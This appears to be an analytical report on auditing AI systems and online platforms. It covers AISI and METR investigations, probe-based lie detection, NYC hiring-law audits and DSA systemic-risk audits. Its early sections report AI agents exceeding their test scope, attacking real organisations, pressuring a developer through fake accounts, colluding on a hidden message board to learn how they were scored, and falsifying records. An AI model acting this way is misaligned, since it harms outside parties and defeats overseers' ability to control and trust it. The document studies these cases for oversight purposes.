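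The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a related problem when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice then. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

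Nine out of 43 is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 11 to 35 percent. The rate applies to one kind of hacking exercise with safeguards off, not to ordinary use.

People disagree about what the incidents reveal about the models' dispositions. If a model attacks a real company because it has good reason to think that the company is simulated, the main fault lies with the people who set up the test. Anthropic took roughly this position in a letter to Congress, attributing the incidents to the misconfiguration rather than to misaligned goals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint about the letter and notes that the company later walked it back. In a harsher assessment of the four incidents in September, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued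 their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment.

The later judgement is more persuasive, because the evidence was available to the models. A tendency to explain away signs of real consequences would also be dangerous outside a test. For example, an agent with access to a company's live database might treat it as a practice copy. The incidents therefore support a narrow claim about dispositions, that these models did not reliably stop when a supposed simulation began to look real. They are weaker evidence about what the same models would do if they were sure their actions affected real people.

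Newer models behaved better in the follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware that they were being evaluated. If training is the cause, users should also see an improvement, but if the models have become better at recognising tests, the results are no reason to expect safer behaviour in use. The count of good and bad runs would look the same either way, so auditors need other evidence to decide between the two explanations.

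### Searching for a hidden objective

A model's internals are one possible source of evidence about how it behaves when it is not being tested. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a team that could only query the model through its API did not.

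The game showed that auditors can sometimes discover a model's hidden objective. But the successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The developers had also planted an objective for the teams to find. A real model may not have a hidden objective, so a team that finds nothing cannot tell whether there was none or the search missed it. Planted objectives can help auditors estimate how often a method succeeds, just as known failures help them test a labeller. However, a handful of teams and one model can give only a rough estimate, and a planted objective may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

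Later results are less favourable to internal access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites a comparison in which lie detectors that read a model's internals did only slightly better than those that used its outputs. It also cites Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies from open-weight models (language models whose weights anyone can download). Existing detectors systematically miss some of these lies, especially when the transcript alone does not reveal them. Neither study repeats the auditing game, so they qualify its result without overturning it.

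### How much access, data and computing power?

Debates about auditors' powers usually concern access to the model. In a study published in November 2026, Goyal and colleagues examined what auditors could achieve with more data or computing power instead of more access. They varied access, data and computing power, and measured how well a simulated auditor performed with each combination.

The simulated auditor is a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. The researchers define its resources as follows:

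- *Access* starts with the model's final output. The next level adds the numerical scores behind that output, and later levels add the model's hidden layers (its intermediate stages of calculation), starting with the one closest to the output and working back towards the input.
- *Data* is the number of queries or transcripts the auditor has for each model.
- *Compute* is the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

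For each combination, the team trained and tested the probe 64 times with different random starting conditions. They then drew curves through combinations that gave the same audit quality, like contour lines on a map. If a curve runs from "much access, little data" to "little access, much data", the auditor can make up for having less of one with more of the other. If more of a resource never improves audit quality, the auditor has no reason to bargain for it.

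| Task | Models audited | Which resource mattered most? | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Data and compute | More data cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Access | AUROC was about 0.50 with the final prediction alone. Full access raised it by about 0.19 on average. |
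| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one hidden layer | The first hidden layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. |

The first task, on fairness, was to estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, a measure similar to the impact ratios in New York's hiring law. This difference depends only on the outputs, so an auditor who sees enough of them can estimate it without looking inside the model. The main obstacle is sampling error. If about half of each group gets a positive prediction, a simple comparison has a standard error of 0.10 with 50 people per group (√(0.25/50 + 0.25/50)) and 0.50 with two people per group. Running more queries reduces this error, but seeing the hidden layers does little to help.

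**Manipulated evidence.** In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had submitted. An auditor who saw only a yes-or-no prediction could do no better than guess, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe, because a "yes" is a plausible answer to either input. Access to the raw score behind the prediction raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added another 0.05, plausibly because it retains information about the input that later layers lose. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, mainly when the auditor could see more than the prediction.

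This result matters for audits in which the company runs the tests and hands over the answers. If auditors doubt this evidence, asking for more of the same kind will not help. They need either internal records that are harder to fake or direct control of the test.

In the third task, the probe had to identify lies told by real language models. The team took about 450 factual statements for each model from Liars' Bench. The model had instructions to answer truthfully in some conversations and to deceive in others. The probe received the question and reply but not these instructions.

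With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, the average AUROC was 0.92. With thirty times as many transcripts but no hidden layers, it was slightly lower, at 0.90. With both the 3,000 transcripts and the hidden layer, it was 0.98. Results varied widely between models. From the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral more data could replace access to hidden layers. A law that set one level of access for all models could therefore require more access than an audit needs for some models and too little for others.

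The probe did not work as well on other kinds of lies. The researchers tested it, without retraining, on models that falsely denied knowing something, chose a different answer under pressure, or misdescribed themselves. With maximum data and full access, its AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on and 0.67 on the new kinds. An AUROC of 0.67 means that the probe ranks a random lie above a random honest reply only two times in three. On one type of lie, it did no better than chance for two of the models. More data made it slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies at every level of hidden-layer access, probably because it became too specialised.

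This seriously limits audits of dispositions. An auditor with a collection of known lies can show that a detector works on similar lies. To conclude that a model is honest in untested situations, the auditor must assume that unknown lies would leave similar internal traces, and Goyal and colleagues found that they often did not.

The study has other limits. Two of its three tasks used small classifiers with five input features and three hidden layers, so the exact amount of one resource needed to replace another may be different for commercial chatbots. The lies in the third task came from a benchmark, and the models told the lies used for training because they were instructed to. The contour plots also show the best of 64 runs on the test set, which inflates the results, although a better method than these probes might achieve more with the same resources. The explanation for the fairness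 result is general enough to apply to larger models, but the finding that one hidden layer is nearly enough to detect lies needs testing on more tasks before lawmakers rely on it.

Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and compute together for each audit objective. A regulator that wants bias statistics could require many queries and leave the company's internals private, while one worried about faked evidence would need to require internal access.

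### The terms of access in practice

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

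Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to see more data, and each visit led them to revise their account substantially. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and restricted access.

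METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement left out three questions that METR had earlier proposed for investigations of this kind:

- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents;
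- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training and how to address it.

The investigators could describe in detail what the agents did in one week of July, but they could not establish what the agents would do elsewhere, which bears most directly on their dispositions. They also could not query the main model, so they could not run new experiments on it.

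The volume of material also weakened the investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that they made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an analysis failed to state plainly that an action was malicious and deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies, but was not confident that it would have detected them. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained records that the agents had falsified in small tests. An auditor of a highly capable model may have to check whether the model, as well as the company, has tampered with the evidence.

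OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to describe the terms and to disclose whether important information was missing. It reported no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. METR also acknowledged that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, though they stood by their conclusions.

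The arrangements since then differ in how much the auditors see and what the company may do to their reports.

| Arrangement | What the auditors see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 | Transcripts, message-board records and interviews, but no access to the main model | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
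| METR staff at Anthropic, from October 15, 2026 | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic has no veto, but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, November 2026 | Access within a scope agreed with each assessor | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Akinai (2026) reports in the Japanese press that six METR staff members have company hardware and a place to work at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's four embedded assessors.

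Embedded auditors can follow up a surprising result with a new question the same day, so they can study dispositions much better than they could with a fixed list of questions. They can look for unguarded behaviour in the company's everyday use of its models as well as in tests. Earlier in 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) tried a similar approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to internal models and their raw reasoning. Embedding auditors also favours a few organisations that companies trust. Goyal and colleagues contrast it with a larger group of auditors who have less access but more independence and could repeat one another's work.

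An auditor with access inside a company may reach a high level of assurance while the public sees little of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR described the gaps as well as it could and noted that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points they would most want to check.

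### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 report is an example of a company arguing for a claim about how its models tend to behave, and METR's response shows how far an outside reviewer could endorse that claim. The report, which covers February to July, raised the company's estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

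Anthropic's argument includes the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from misalignment it already knows about is low, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally. It supports the last claim with its experience of earlier models and of adversarially designed training processes, an examination of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. Anthropic says each of these makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it combines them to reach "very unlikely".

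This is a reasonable way to build a case from imperfect evidence, but the case is weaker if all its parts could fail for the same reason. Two checks that each miss a problem 20 percent of the time will both miss it only 4 percent of the time if their errors are unrelated. If one cause makes both fail, that figure could be as high as 20 percent. Evaluation awareness is a possible common cause, since it could have made earlier models look safe as well as the current ones.

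In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote on October 20 that their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

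The review was relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues did it before METR's staff had employee-like access, relying solely on the internal version of the report and not testing the models themselves. Their criticism of the argument does not depend on such tests, but their agreement that the risk was low is more provisional because it rests on an estimate of what the models could do.

Capabilities are easier to audit than dispositions because one success proves that a model can do something, though it is harder to prove that a model cannot. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. With some further information from Anthropic, METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

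An argument that models are safe because their capabilities are limited also becomes weaker as models become more capable, even if their dispositions don't change. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

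## What does a finding of compliance establish?

When auditors check a company against a law or a written policy, a finding of compliance can mean that a required document exists, that the company does what the document describes, or that doing so reduces harm. Auditors usually have evidence only about documents and conduct, although readers usually care most about harm.

Suppose the company's policy for the teenagers' chatbot requires staff to review every conversation flagged for self-harm within 24 hours. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that the policy exists. To check whether the company follows it, the auditor could sample 500 flagged conversations and measure how long each waited for review. If staff reviewed 400 of them within 24 hours, the company followed its policy in 80 percent of the sampled cases. That figure does not show whether the reviews protect anyone. The flagging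 system may miss teenagers who only hint at self-harm, the reviewers may have no power to do anything useful, and a day may be too long for someone in crisis. To show that the reviews reduce harm, someone would have to compare what happens to similar teenagers with and without them, which the auditor's sample does not do.

The problem is worse when the company writes the policy itself. Suppose staff finished 490 of the same 500 reviews within 72 hours. If the company extends the deadline to 72 hours, compliance rises from 80 to 98 percent, even though the reviews were done no faster. A company that sets a strict rule and sometimes breaks it will have a lower compliance rate than one that always follows a lax rule. Compliance rates are therefore a poor way to compare companies, and they give every company a reason to set laxer rules.

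Defenders of this kind of audit can reply that good procedures tend to produce good results. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) relies on that premise. The researchers built an assessment from staff interviews and a rubric of best practices, and tried it on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a tool that allocates housing assistance at a public agency. They do not try to establish that better procedures cause better outcomes, which they say would take long-running studies across many fields. Their assessors examine both results and procedures because each is an incomplete sign of quality. The premise is reasonable, but an auditor who relies on it assumes that the policy works.

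### The impact ratio and what it leaves out

New York City's hiring law is a partial exception, because its auditors must report a result, the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80, which is exactly the regulators' warning threshold.

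The calculation covers only applicants whose sex or race the auditor knows. If another 50 people applied without stating their sex, the auditor would have to report that number but leave them out of the ratio. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much such applicants could change the ratio if they all belonged to one group.

| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
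|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All women, and the tool advanced none of them | 40/150 = 0.27 | 0.53 |
| All women, and the tool advanced all of them | 90/150 = 0.60 | 1.20 |

Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the extremes are unlikely, but missing data are common. Of the 116 audits they collected, 83 percent lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and several lacked it for a large majority. Where the audits disclosed the number missing, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure falls to 28 percent.

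The formula also does not account for chance. With 100 applicants in each group, a ratio of 0.80 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the tool might treat women much worse than men or slightly better. Auditors are also allowed to omit any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, and they often omit Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers can choose any cut-off. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 15 of them are men, 5% of women and 15% of men get an interview, a ratio of 0.33. The published ratio would still be 1, which is correct but does not show this disparity.

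Some audits do not describe the employer's own applicants. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. About 16 percent of the reports used test data instead of real applications. Gerchick and colleagues found cases in which the auditor had produced the scores with a random number generator, which would give every group similar results however the real tool behaved. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. If recruiters routinely overrule the tool, an audit of the tool alone can be accurate but describe hardly any hiring decisions.

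### What the New York record shows

The earliest evidence about the law comes from *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), for which 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 267 of the employers had open jobs in the city's jurisdiction when a student visited, and the students found 14 audit reports among them. The rate was about 5 percent both for these employers and for the full sample, so employers with no New York vacancies do not explain the low rate.

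Wright and colleagues could not tell whether the other 95 percent had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses the score to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each largely decides for itself whether it is covered. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not apply, or might have commissioned an audit and withheld it on legal advice. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, so they can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

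The same discretion probably affects the published results. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the impact ratios in the audits they collected were above 0.8. An employer with a low ratio has good reason to keep it private, because the city's fines are at most $547,500 a year for a continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. In the larger collection from July 2023 to November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both findings can be true because one audit contains many ratios. If 4 percent of ratios were below 0.8 and the ratios were independent, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56 percent chance of including at least one below 0.8.

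The city's own checks were weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The responsible agency had looked at 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. During this period, a clean record with the agency was almost no evidence that an employer had followed the law.

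Enforcement may have improved since then. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has a larger budget, a new research division and a more aggressive commissioner. Better enforcement should produce more audits and more accurate ones. But it would not show whether the law has reduced discrimination, which Wright and colleagues thought researchers had no way to know.

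### European audits of systemic risk

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced a longer record of audits. In August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to the DSA's list of very large online search engines (Peers, 2026), so OpenAI will need the kind of annual audit that social media platforms have had since 2024.

The overall results can look very good or very bad. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* reports that first-round auditors judged companies compliant with more than 85 percent of the requirements on average. Yet Gjorgjiev (2026) counts negative conclusions in every first-round report except Wikipedia's. In the second round, 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat's was positive with comments, and only the pornography site Stripchat's was fully positive. Auditors reach a separate conclusion on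 each obligation, and a few failures can make the overall opinion negative. Readers can therefore learn little about any particular risk from an overall result, good or bad.

The obligations that matter for effects on users are in Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess systemic risks and reduce them. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports on these articles. Most conclusions were positive or positive with comments. The auditors mostly checked procedure: whether the platform had a documented process for assessing risks, had linked each risk to a countermeasure, and had paperwork that matched the law's requirements.

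Even the criticisms were procedural. A platform must assess risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal rules about when to do this. None suggested that a particular feature should have been assessed but was not, which would have required deciding what counts as a critical impact.

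The auditor gives a single conclusion for all of Article 34(1), which lists well-being among many other risks, so well-being gets no separate conclusion. A positive conclusion means only that the platform's process for assessing all of these risks, from illegal content to elections, was adequate.

### When auditors give no opinion

In the first round, auditors gave no conclusion on systemic risk for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress. The Commission was already investigating all four, and the auditors argued that it might have relevant evidence they had not seen. An industry group that includes the large accounting firms had recommended this approach. Albert suspects that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them.

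*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that the accounting firm EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the duty to protect minors, and that KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. Holznagel finds nothing in the Act that permits this. An open investigation is also a weak reason to withhold a conclusion, because auditors never have all the evidence and usually deal with this by explaining what their conclusion is based on. FTI Consulting, the auditor of X (formerly Twitter), did reach conclusions while an investigation was open. Because the other firms were more cautious, parents and regulators got no independent opinion on systemic risk at three of the platforms they worry about most.

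### Whose definition the auditor used

When EY audited Facebook, it mostly copied its criteria from the text of the law and added "management's definition" of vague terms where one existed. Its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and its report left Meta to interpret ambiguous terms. For example, platforms must decide some user complaints in a "timely" way, which Facebook defined as 72 hours. Facebook also defined "frequently" posting illegal content as seven or more infringements in a year, and the penalty for seven was a 24-hour block. Holznagel considers that threshold surprisingly lenient. This resembles the invented self-harm policy, since the company supplies both the conduct and the standard for judging it.

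An auditor who uses a literal criterion can also miss a failure to achieve the law's purpose. Platforms must offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not save this choice, so users had to keep making it. EY did not treat this as a problem. It had not defined what a real choice would require, so it had no standard for failing the setting.

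Different auditors can also mean different things by the same verdict. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors checked eight platforms' compliance with the rule that influencers must be able to label their advertising. All eight passed, although the auditors seemed to understand the rule differently and tested compliance with different degrees of rigour. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) found significant problems in how the auditors of 19 services verified transparency practices, which ought to be much easier to check than effects on mental health.

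The recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, got the least scrutiny. In its report on YouTube, EY explicitly gives no assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording for TikTok and LinkedIn. Yet if a video feed makes some teenagers miserable, its recommendations are a likely cause. *Evaluating Systemic Risk Management Under the DSA*, from the Brussels research centre CERRE, likewise finds that the auditors checked for processes and policies on systemic risk, and that the reports contain little information about whether platforms achieve results.

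### A breach that did not have to be reported

A law's definitions can exclude an event before any auditor is involved. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Goyal and colleagues explain that developers must report only "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Nobody was hurt, and the agents were being evaluated at the time.

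An auditor who checked whether OpenAI had met this reporting duty would have correctly found nothing missing, even though something serious had happened. Readers could not have relied on that finding to rule out a serious event.

Exempting evaluations from reporting is sensible when the behaviour stays inside the test, because testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour and companies might test less if they had to report every success. That reason no longer applies once agents attack a real company, which is a victim whether or not the agents were being evaluated. Lawmakers could keep the exception for contained tests and still require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to somebody else's systems. An auditor can point out such a gap but cannot close it by applying the existing definition more carefully.

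### Who pays and who sets the scope

Auditors also depend on the companies they examine, which affects what they choose to look at. In New York, in Illinois and under the DSA, the company under audit selects and pays the auditor. An auditor who wants another contract has a reason to ask whether a policy exists, which the auditor can prove by showing the document, rather than whether the policy protects teenagers, which requires judgement and may anger the client.

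X's audits show how this pressure can work. FTI was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. Among other things, it found that X had not properly assessed how its content recommendations, moderation and advertising affected those risks. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but show them to fewer people, and FTI criticised X for treating this only as a safeguard when it might also create risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the open investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then hired a different firm, BDO, which followed the industry guidance and gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation.

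Albert thinks X replaced an inconvenient auditor with one it could expect to stay silent. X's motives are uncertain. Companies are allowed to change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require them to, so that auditors don't grow too close to their clients. Whatever the reason, the change removed negative findings from the latest report, as other auditors have probably noticed, without any sign that X had fixed the problems.

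The contract can limit what an audit examines even when the auditor is willing to be critical. EY agreed in advance not to interpret the law for Meta. METR's investigators at OpenAI worked from seven agreed questions. Desai warns that customers may mistake favourable findings within a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system, and that a developer who dislikes a finding may press the assessor to narrow the scope further. Readers therefore need to know what the company and the auditor agreed to leave out, and who asked for the omission.

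An auditor who helped design a company's controls can check fairly honestly whether staff operate them as designed. Assessing the design itself would mean judging their own work, so they are likely to skip that question or answer it generously. The DSA's ban on firms that recently sold the company related services covers the most obvious cases, but auditors still have a reason to please a company that might hire them again. To remove that incentive, a regulator or an industry-wide fund would have to choose and pay the auditors, as Brundage and colleagues envisage for their higher assurance levels.

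### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

An accurate finding reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, Harvard, November 2026) is the broadest attempt so far to check whether anyone does. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports on advanced AI models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

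The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179, or 86 percent. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly attributed it to the finding. The researchers documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

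These figures are strong evidence that the public usually cannot tell whether a company has acted, but much weaker evidence that companies do nothing. A developer may fix a problem quietly, may have known about it already, or may replace the model before anyone publishes the finding. Companies also have reasons not to announce that an outsider found a flaw in their safeguards. The true share of ignored findings could be far below 86 percent, but the study's method cannot determine how far.

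Most of these reports were evaluations that no law required anyone to answer. The DSA does require an answer. X was free to reject FTI's recommendations, and did, but it had to publish its reasons. The Belfer Center's researchers recommend similar formal rules for AI, covering access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, based on those in industries such as food, drugs and transport.

### The case for compliance audits

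The weaknesses of these audits are known mostly because the audits created records. Before the DSA reports came out, nobody outside Facebook knew that it allowed itself 72 hours to decide a complaint. Critics can now argue that 72 hours is too long, and a regulator can set a shorter limit. In New York, the Comptroller's staff could catch the city's errors because employers had published their audits under common rules. A confidential review by a trusted expert might have been more thorough, but outsiders couldn't have checked it this way.

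Gerchick and colleagues show that such records can easily be lost, because some employers or auditors overwrote the previous year's audit at the same web address and the city kept no central collection. They recommend that companies file audits with the enforcement agency, keep old versions online and use a standard format. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe a searchable public library of platforms' DSA risk assessments and audits, built by their publication rather than by the Commission.

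Compliance audits plausibly also deter false claims, because lying is riskier for a company that expects an outsider to compare its statements with its logs. The available numbers do not test this well. KPMG (2026), which itself audits platforms, reports that negative conclusions under the DSA fell from 11 to 6 percent between the first and second rounds. Companies may have improved, but X's switch to a firm that withheld its conclusions would also reduce the number of negative ones, and four new platforms joined in the second round. The published shares of positive, qualified and negative conclusions add up to 100 percent in both rounds, so they appear to leave out the obligations on which auditors gave no conclusion.

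Regulators can enforce written duties more easily than good intentions. New York can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day without proving that the employer discriminated against anyone. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency obligations, though it relied on its own investigation and had still not ruled on systemic risk. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a post for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes EU regulators as testing platforms' risk assessments, including on addictive design and children's safety. If regulators challenge the substance of these assessments, auditors will find it harder to check only the paperwork.

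The criteria can improve without new legislation. The DSA requires terms and conditions to be in plain language, and FTI assessed this with readability tests and disclosed the benchmark, so readers can dispute the score or the choice of test. Holznagel wants auditors to do the same for every vague term, even if they reach different interpretations, because open disagreement would help regulators and courts settle on a standard. This would work well for words such as "timely", but for "serious negative consequences" to a person's mental well-being, auditors would first need a way to measure those consequences.

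New York City has started to look for that kind of evidence separately from its audits. The City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated employment decision tools, affect employees.

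## Can an audit measure how a chatbot changes a user's attachments and relationships?

Relational effects are changes in how much a user trusts, depends on or feels attached to a chatbot, or in the user's relationships with other people. To find out whether the teenagers' chatbot has such effects, an auditor would have to study teenagers as well as the chatbot's replies. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun running such studies, mostly with adults. The effects they have found are small on average, vary from person to person and are hard to trace to a particular product.

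### Harm that no single reply contains

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues argue in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (2024, since revised) that safety evaluations miss harms that build up through repeated exchanges. They call these "interaction harms" and give three reasons why evaluators overlook them.

Most evaluations are single-turn, meaning that a tester sends one prompt and judges one reply. The few longer ones usually assume a malicious user trying to break the model. Evaluators also don't vary the form of their prompts to reflect different users, although models adapt to the person they seem to be talking to. A teenager who treats the chatbot as a friend may get different replies from one who treats it as a search engine. Finally, evaluators measure the chatbot's outputs rather than their impact on users. A labeller can establish that a reply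 is warm, but can't tell from the reply whether its warmth made someone dependent.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe two ways a conversation can do harm that a single-turn test misses. Harm is *compositional* when each reply is benign but the pattern across replies is harmful. It is *emergent* when the harmful behaviour appears only after several turns.

Suppose a 15-year-old tells the chatbot that her friend Priya has left her out of a group chat. The chatbot replies that being left out hurts, and asks how she is feeling. She says she might skip Priya's birthday, and it replies that she is allowed to put herself first. She says that talking to it is easier than talking to her mother, and it says it is glad she feels comfortable and that she can come back whenever she likes. When she decides to miss football practice and stay in, it agrees that she deserves a quiet evening and offers to keep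 her company.

An annotator who judged these four replies separately would probably pass them all, because each is kind, contains no dangerous information and does not encourage secrecy. Together, however, they endorse her withdrawal from a friend and a team, let a remark about her mother pass, and offer the chatbot as a substitute. The harm, if there is any, is compositional. Suppose the conversation continues and, 20 messages later, the chatbot tells her that it gets lonely when she is away. The same annotator would fail that reply at once, but this harm is emergent, so a test that stopped after the first message would never elicit it.

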